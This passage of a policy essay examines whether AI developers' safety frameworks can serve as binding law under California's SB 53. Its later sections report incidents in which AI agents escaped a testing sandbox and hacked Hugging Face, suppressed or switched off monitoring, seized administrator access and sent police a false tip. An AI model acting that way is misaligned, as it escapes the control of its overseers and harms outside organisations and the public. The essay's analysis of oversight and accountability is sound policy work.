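But unlike the coal figures, which record what mines had achieved, a framework records only what a company says it will do. In 2024 nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without also refusing many harmless ones, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that anyone would work it out by a particular date. A developer could have sincerely promised such safeguards and failed to build them. The if-then form mostly solves this problem, because a company that can't build the safeguards can always hold back the model, though doing so may be ruinously expensive.

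Evidence that a rule is feasible therefore helps legislators set a minimum. It does not give them a reason to require only what companies have offered, since Westmoreland could truthfully have said that its own safety rules were feasible.

### What lawmakers can learn

Published frameworks let legislators compare different ways of dealing with the same danger. Suppose one company gives outside testers ten days and another gives them thirty, and the second company's testers find most of the serious flaws after day fifteen. Legislators would then have good evidence that ten days is too short, which they would not have had if the law had fixed ten days for everyone from the start.

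Anthropic has called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base", but how much evidence it adds depends on what companies publish. In this example, legislators need to know when the testers found each flaw, but SB 53 requires only a summary of the results. Legislators also need companies to follow their frameworks. Otherwise, they will mistake the results of ten days of testing for the results of thirty. They can't judge which framework works best by counting disasters, because there should be very few.

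This is a good argument for letting frameworks differ for a while, but not for leaving them as the only rule permanently, since there is little point in collecting evidence for years and never acting on it. Ziosi and her co-authors say that American AI law should not end with SB 53. A federal law that blocked new state rules would let California keep gathering evidence but stop it from using much of what it learned.

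### Has the company agreed to the rule?

The office of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said on the California State Senate website that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had made them. This suggests an argument from consent, that a company can hardly complain about having to obey a rule it has already accepted.

But agreeing to do something is different from agreeing to be punished for not doing it. Someone who tells her friends that she will run every morning has not agreed to let the city fine her if she doesn't. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go further than the law or differ from it. If Anthropic has consented to legal enforcement of either document, it is the compliance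 framework.

Even there the consent is partial, because the law required Anthropic to have a framework. Anthropic did choose most of the content, knowing that the state could fine it for breaking its commitments, so it is hard for the company to call a fine unfair. But consent is least useful against developers that have never promised anything, and those may be the ones a regulator worries about most.

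### Is a published policy a promise?

If a framework were a promise to the public, the company would owe it to someone to follow the framework, and consent to legal enforcement would matter less. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains promises by the expectations they create. Suppose a woman deliberately assures a friend that she will drive him to hospital on Tuesday, knowing that he wants to be sure of it, and both understand what she is doing. On Scanlon's account, she then has to drive him, even if she never said "I promise", unless he releases her or she has some special justification.

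Scanlon also describes a weaker duty. If she had only led him to expect a lift, perhaps by careless talk, and he would lose a lot by counting on it, she would have to take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. Warning him in time to book a taxi might be enough.

Some of the companies' commitments look like promises in the full sense. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies told governments that they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The governments wanted that assurance, and the companies meant to give it.

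An ordinary safety framework is harder to classify. Companies publish frameworks partly to reassure people, but a framework gives little assurance to a reader who knows the company may revise it next month. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. A company that includes such a clause has promised less, but it has been honest about the limits of its promise.

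Most frameworks therefore seem to create something closer to Scanlon's weaker duty, under which the company may change its mind if it gives people enough warning. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, but the company can publish the change up to thirty days after making it, so people may get no advance warning. If the framework were a full promise, the company would need the public's consent before changing it, and the public has no obvious way to give that except through its legislature.

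The company's duty to keep its promises could be stronger if others have relied on them. A hospital, for example, might have chosen a model because its developer promised thirty days of outside testing. American courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if the person who made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and not enforcing it would be unjust. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks consumers could also use the disclosures required by SB 53 as evidence of unfair or deceptive practices under consumer-protection law.

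But reliance picks out the wrong people. Most of those who would die in an engineered pandemic have probably never heard of a safety framework, let alone relied on one. They would have a much stronger complaint than the hospital, but it would be about the danger the company exposed them to, and it would be just as strong if the company had never promised anything. Legislators may have relied on the companies more than anyone, by putting off stricter laws, but they don't need a promise because they can pass those laws.

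A company's promise to follow its safety framework is a good reason to hold it to that framework, and people can fairly blame the company if it breaks the promise. But the promise doesn't show that the framework is strict enough to serve as a minimum, let alone as the whole rule. If the framework is too weak, the company could keep its promise and still protect nobody, so the public would still need a law requiring stronger safeguards.

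### When could the framework be the whole rule?

Braithwaite was willing to leave some subjects almost entirely to company rules, provided an agency approved them. For example, each coal mine could have its own company-written plan for holding up the roof, because the rock and the mining methods varied. The miners who worked under the roof also had a strong reason to read the plan, and in some cases their protests had made officials withdraw approval.

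By contrast, he thought the limit on coal dust, which damages miners' lungs, should be "national and nonnegotiable", not set by local agreement, and that a mine that couldn't meet it should close.

Much of a safety framework resembles a roof plan, because developers can reasonably differ over who sits on a safety committee, which tools their testers use and how they store their weights. An agency could approve each company's arrangements separately. The level of risk that a release may impose on strangers is more like the dust limit. Those strangers are also worse placed than the miners, because they may not know which release puts them at risk.

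## Why might developers' frameworks be a poor basis for binding rules?

The people who write a developer's safety framework work for a company that profits from the release, and they decide how much danger is acceptable and how to test for it. People outside the company whom the release puts at risk have no part in writing the framework. Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had sought outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning outside research and industry forums, and almost every other company scored zero. The responsibilities of OpenAI's leadership include "accepting residual risks", though much of that risk falls on people outside the company.

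Defenders can answer that the public had a say, because Californians elected the legislators who passed SB 53, and legislators often leave details to others. But these legislators voted for a list of ten topics and left each company to decide how much risk to accept. When legislators leave details to an agency, the agency at least has no product to sell. Companies have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but these can be too weak, as in the invented example of the $1 billion release.

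### What the companies have written

A company with a stake in the outcome could still write good rules, so it matters what the frameworks contain. At SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They weighted four areas equally: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who in the company is responsible. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two more checked the results for consistency.

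Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Some of the lowest scores were for having a way to find kinds of risk that a company had not already listed. Nine companies scored zero on this, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%.

All twelve also scored below 25% on saying how much risk they would tolerate. None gave both a probability and a size of harm, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Nor did any set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model. If these frameworks became law, an attorney general could hardly prove that a company had exceeded an "acceptable" level of risk that it never defined.

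The scores are low partly because the researchers set a high bar, which they call aspirational. They also checked only whether a framework contained a promise, so a company could score well with a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it, while a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

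Most companies could have promised much more in their frameworks. A company that copied the best part of every rival's framework would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Managing the risks of frontier AI is a young field, but that is a poor excuse for weak governance. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on having internal auditors check their work on AI risk, which takes no new science. The field's youth does excuse low scores in analysing risk, where even the best parts combined would have scored only 39%.

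SB 53 does little to raise these standards. ARI argues that nothing in the law stops a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the policy writer Dean Ball sees this openness as arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument is persuasive for testing methods but less so for internal audits, which other industries have used for decades.

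### The White House commitments

Grading a framework shows what a company has promised but not whether it keeps its promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what companies had done about eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Fifteen companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

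The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores fit 17%.

A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the sixteen companies barely develop models, so they have few weights to protect. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and so could hardly fail.

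The study therefore gives better evidence about the promises than about the companies. Two researchers independently answered all 30 questions for all sixteen companies and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers before settling them with their colleagues. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording. For instance, the companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would break that commitment.

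SB 53 improves on the White House commitments by making developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and by penalising false statements, but it still lets a company make promises that nobody can check.

### A different law for each company

Suppose two developers release similar models after ten days of outside testing. One had promised thirty days and the other five. Only the developer that promised thirty has broken SB 53, though both have exposed the public to about the same danger.

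Basing binding rules on developers' frameworks fits poorly with the rule of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a legal system needs general, understandable rules that don't change too often for people to follow. A dozen companies' documents, which each company can rewrite, seem to fall far short of these requirements.

A defender of SB 53 could reply that it is a general rule, because it requires every large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Contract law is general in the same way. If one builder promises a slate roof and another promises tiles, each must install something different, and few people would call this unfair. A company is also unlikely to be surprised by a rule it wrote itself.

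But the homeowner who gets tiles agreed to them, and probably paid less, whereas the people a framework is supposed to protect did not agree to it. American factories are a better comparison. Each has its own permit for the pollution it releases into rivers, but officials write these permits by applying common standards to each site. SB 53 has no common standard for how much risk a developer may take, so one framework may be weaker than another only because the company preferred it. The law would then give people less protection from one company than from another for no good reason.

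### Why a careful promise costs more

SB 53 can also penalise a careful company but not a careless one. Suppose two developers, Cedar and Flint, each release ten models a year. Cedar promises at least thirty days of outside testing. It gives eight models thirty days but the other two only twenty, because a rival is about to release something similar. Flint promises "appropriate" outside testing and gives every model ten days.

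| | Cedar | Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | At least 30 days | "Appropriate" testing |
| Total outside testing in the year | 280 days | 100 days |
| Releases that clearly broke the promise | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum penalty, at one violation per release | $2 million | $0 |

Flint's testers had barely a third as much time as Cedar's, yet only Cedar is in trouble. The attorney general could argue that Flint's ten days were not "appropriate", but would need experts to prove it, and Flint would hire its own experts to dispute it.

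Cedar's lawyers could remove the risk without adding a day of testing. They could copy Flint's wording or promise twenty days, the least that Cedar ever does. That promise would be honest and easy to check, but Cedar could then give every model only twenty days without breaking it, and the total would fall from 280 days to 200. In general, a company that wants never to break its framework can promise no more than the least it ever does, even if it usually does more.

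Cedar may still have reasons to promise thirty days. If the promise wins it a hospital chain that brings in $5 million a year in profit, it can afford the $2 million. The attorney general might also ask for much less than the maximum, since the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. And good lawyers could write a precise promise with sensible exceptions, such as letting Cedar stop early if the outside team confirmed in writing that it had finished. The law still gives companies a reason to be vague, even though it doesn't force them to be.

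xAI's experience illustrates the danger of printing a number. According to Gallagher, who writes about research by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%. It said that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Critics could catch xAI out only because it had named a figure, and most companies had named none. This happened before SB 53 took effect, so the only penalty was bad publicity.

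Anthropic has dealt with the problem through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls "significantly thinner" than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher objects that the framework defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also graded the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Gallagher thinks Anthropic was minimising its legal commitments. A kinder explanation is that the company can set itself more ambitious goals in a document that can't get it fined. Either way, the threat of a penalty has kept the more demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

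### How much does a $1 million fine matter?

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every thirteen minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the weakness of the fine, because most of that revenue comes from models already on sale and would arrive whether or not the company broke the law. It also uses revenue rather than profit, and a developer with huge sales can still lose money. The fine should instead be compared with the company's gain from the violation. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's revenue by 2%, half of it profit. Skipping twenty days of testing would then earn the developer about $22 million.

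A single $1 million fine would not deter a company that cared only about that profit. The attorney general could try to count several violations, but it would take 22 at the maximum penalty to cancel the profit. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost government contracts might cost far more than the fine, and an official finding that the company broke the law could make all three more likely.

Raising the maximum fine would, by itself, make the problem of vague promises worse. If the maximum were $100 million, Cedar's two shortened tests could cost it $200 million, while Flint would still face no fine. Cedar would then have a much stronger reason to copy Flint's wording. Large fines make more sense in the EU, where the Code of Practice sets some minimum requirements that a company can't escape by promising less.

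### Anthropic changes its policy

A company can also rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient. The best-known example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

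Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons, but also turned some of its stricter future commitments, such as protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry. It would now take those measures only if other companies did so too or if it had a clear lead. In exchange, it promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding.

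Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that it could not clearly determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models had learned enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't resolve the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The second reason was that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and here Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

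Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 and led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons. He was more worried about the next set of thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

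In a passage quoted by Gallagher, Karnofsky wrote that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. But if he is right about the pressure, a law that simply enforced the old policy could have increased it. The company would have faced a penalty for releasing a model above the threshold without the safeguards, while still deciding for itself whether the model was above the threshold. Letting the developer make that decision would be a bigger problem than having a strict threshold.

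Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic never meant to pause alone while its rivals carried on. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the first version had a much narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened it.

Many people had understood the policy differently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, an online forum, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company. A critic also argued that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky agreed that such claims were probably partly true,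 but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, said he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway. If it had kept the pledge and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little to the danger, even if that was untrue. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

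Anthropic explained its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had given AI progress at twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of acceleration that would cross one of its thresholds. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to check.

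As their defenders usually point out, frameworks have to change as people learn more. Anthropic had issued four more versions of its policy by July 8, not necessarily weakening it each time. Laws change too, but a company that wants a weaker law has to persuade legislators, who answer to voters, and opponents can argue against the change before the vote. Anthropic could drop its pledge without persuading anyone outside the company. The pledge was voluntary, but SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop it just as easily from the framework that the state enforces.

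Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise were also a better argument for a law covering all developers than for the change itself. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A rule that applied to every developer would have reduced that difficulty. Williams and Freund similarly wrote at the time that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

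### Can a whole industry be careless?

Legislators might avoid relying on any one company by requiring whatever most developers already do. American courts considered a similar standard in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the crews had missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that radios were not yet standard equipment, since only one tug company on the coast supplied them to its whole fleet.

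The federal appeals court held the tugs responsible anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable by then. Other tug owners' practice was evidence of how much care was reasonable, but the court had to decide what care the law required.

The same distinction applies to safety frameworks. A common promise, such as protecting weights from theft, is evidence of what every developer could do. But a process for finding unfamiliar risks may be necessary even if almost no developer has one. One careful company can also be evidence of what others could do, as the tug company with radios was. Anthropic once committed to testing its models at fixed intervals of time and of added computing power, but most of its rivals made no such commitment. A regulator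 could ask those rivals why they couldn't do the same.

Some frameworks use industry practice as their standard. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured their own risks against what competitors were doing, or allowed themselves weaker safeguards if a competitor had them. If one developer lowers its standards, the others may then lower theirs without breaking any promise. Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic's new policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and they cost about the same.

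*The T.J. Hooper* is less helpful where no good safeguard exists yet. Radios were on sale in 1928, but there is no proven method of keeping control of a highly capable AI model. A court could reasonably blame a developer for ignoring an available and affordable precaution, but not for failing to invent one. That leaves open whether the developer should have released the model without such a precaution, which its competitors' conduct would not settle either.

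The tug owner also learned what the law required only after the barges had sunk. That was hard on the owner, but the court could make it pay for the lost coal. A developer might be unable to pay for an AI catastrophe, so someone has to set the standard before release.

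## What happened when frameworks first had legal force?

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group made a second accusation in September. California sued the company in November, but under much older laws, and no court had ruled on that case by November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Most of the evidence from the first year therefore consists of allegations by OpenAI's critics and admissions by OpenAI, which says it has complied with SB 53.

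### A disputed safeguard

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The company did so without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report that came with the model.

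A High rating calls for safeguards against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI took clear steps against misuse. According to *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers, it trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords, and had automated monitors send suspicious requests to a weaker model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had neglected the safeguards meant to deal with a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. According to Nolan's Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods.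 It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had clarified the point in the safety report.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. OpenAI could have done that easily, because SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time. Because OpenAI published the clarification with the model, nobody outside the company could question it until the decision had been made.

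OpenAI's reading also depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. The company said the model had shown none in "proxy evaluations", which test something related that is easier to measure, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks independently.

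OpenAI treated doubt in two different ways in the same release. It applied the safeguards against misuse even though it couldn't prove that the model had dangerous cyber abilities. It also couldn't prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but for that risk it relied on indirect tests and left the extra safeguards off. There may have been a good technical reason for this, since indirect tests can be informative. But the framework left the choice to OpenAI, and an official who wanted to challenge it would have needed to know a lot about testing AI models. Such a challenge would be much harder than one against a company that promised thirty days of testing and stopped after ten.

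### Who decides what a framework means?

If California had taken the February dispute to court, a judge would have had to decide how to read an unclear promise. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. But they are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule, because people deserve fair warning of what is punishable. Under SB 53, the developer both writes the rule and pays the fine for breaking it, so the first principle counts against the developer and the second in its favour.

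The first principle seems stronger here. A company needs little warning about a sentence it wrote, and it can ask its own staff what they meant. Reading unclear promises strictly would also make vague wording riskier for companies, which currently have a reason to prefer it. A court would only have to accept what a careful reader would have understood the words to mean before the dispute began, not whatever a critic thought they meant.

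No judge considered any of this in February. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so OpenAI's interpretation stood by default. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

The Midas Project isn't a neutral observer, as it had criticised OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed it for its communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Encode received a similar demand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and wanted to find out whether competitors were involved in the groups' work. Johnston suspected that OpenAI might be trying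 to overwhelm his group with paperwork. Whatever the reason, a law that relies on small non-profits to notice violations works less well if they must spend their time answering subpoenas.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer) left the isolated system where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off their usual safety filters, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

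NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The February argument then resumed. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models. The framework requires those safeguards for large-scale internal use, and it is debatable whether hundreds of agents taking a test qualify.

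SB 53 reportedly did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. According to KQED, developers must report critical safety incidents only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

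KQED treats this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test. The state could perhaps have disputed that, because testing whether a model can hack differs from testing whether it will deceive its developer. But a reporting duty is little use if officials must win an argument over its wording before they can learn that anything happened.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the danger that a model used inside the company will evade the people overseeing it. But if a model does this and breaks into another company, the developer may not have to report it as long as nobody is hurt, so the law may give the state no way to find out whether the framework worked. Even when the law does require a report, the developer doesn't have to make it public.

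OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. KQED notes that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong. He said he had worked to produce a bill that the governor would sign and did not consider the job finished.

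### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents and protect against hacking throughout development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

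OpenAI had been much less keen on state rules a year earlier. In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) proposed that the state treat developers as complying with its requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin described the letter as an attempt to "gut" SB 53. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only suggested how to harmonise it with other standards. Calvin found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now spoke of its support for SB 53. But he welcomed the new request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before release.

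OpenAI's proposal would have closed the gap that the July attack exposed, but it was shaped quite closely around that attack. It would have defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. In another incident, according to California, a group of OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI. Because this involved no outside organisation, the developer might not have to count it as a serious incident. The definition also would not clearly cover a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

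These examples are a reason to be cautious about letting companies define what they must report. Each company knows its own accidents best, and a definition based on one accident may not cover the next. A broader rule might require developers to report whenever a model takes a serious action outside the limits its developer set, whoever the victim is. Officials would have to sort through more reports of trivial events, but they would find out about the attack on OpenAI's own systems as well as the one on Hugging Face.

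OpenAI made its request in the last days of the California legislature's session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the changes did not pass.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second accusation concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to comply with the law and published in May. The framework divides severe risks into four categories: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI promised to assess each new model in every category and give it a risk tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards the company will apply.

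OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the three safety reports gave a tier in any category. The reports for GPT-5.6 and Astra instead measured the models against the Preparedness Framework, the company's older internal policy.

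Using the older policy could matter because, according to The Midas Project, the two documents don't cover the same dangers. It says the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control. Outsiders had the most reason to want an assessment of that danger, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company by September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its safety practices lined up with particular regulatory requirements. On its website, OpenAI describes the newer document as applying "relevant parts" of its approach to specific legal obligations.

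This reply explains why OpenAI has two documents but not why it published no tiers. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework apparently includes a promise to assign tiers. OpenAI could comply without doing anything new only if the framework merely described practices it already followed. A better defence might be that OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and concluded that it had no duty to publish them, but the replies that Fortune printed did not include this argument. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and a summary that left out the results in all four categories would be hard to defend.

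The September accusation is much easier to check than the one from February. Anyone can see whether a safety report contains risk tiers without measuring autonomy. If the accusation is correct, officials with no expertise in AI could enforce this part of the framework. The maximum penalty would depend on how they counted violations. At $1 million per violation, it would be $3 million if they counted each of the three releases once, or $12 million if they counted all twelve missing categories separately.

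The tiers could matter in Europe too. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four categories match the dangers that the Code of Practice requires signatories to cover. The Code also requires OpenAI to justify each release to the EU's AI Office, so European officials could find out about any unpublished tiers by asking.

### California sues under older laws

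On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public-nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

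The complaint's title page doesn't list SB 53, and its opening pages and the reports by NPR and the Associated Press don't mention a claim under it. The law could still be relevant, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. But Bonta did not present the case as a test of whether OpenAI had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's published commitments are still important to the case. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He says these statements misled people because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite having evidence that its safeguards were too weak. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

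These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute them in court, but some of the facts behind them come from the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta also says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

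The figure of 80 came from an investigation that Bonta began after the attack. His office subpoenaed OpenAI and accuses the company of obstructing the investigation, saying it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical reports, including independent ones. If Bonta is right about what he received, even a state that can subpoena documents has struggled to learn how often the company lost control of its models.

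OpenAI also objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found. This is a fair objection to the remedy, because a court order against OpenAI would not directly bind Anthropic or Meta, and OpenAI might lose ground to them if it had to slow down. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct, because other companies' failures to contain their models do not show that OpenAI took enough care.

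### Why not SB 53?

Bonta hasn't publicly explained why he relied on older laws, but their advantages are fairly clear.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state has to prove** | The developer broke its framework or another duty in the act | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | The conduct affected many people, and the harm outweighed its social value |
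| **Role of the developer's own promises** | They supply most of the rule | They can show that it misled people | The state can win without them |
| **What a court can order** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, repayment of money, and changes to the business | Changes that end the nuisance |

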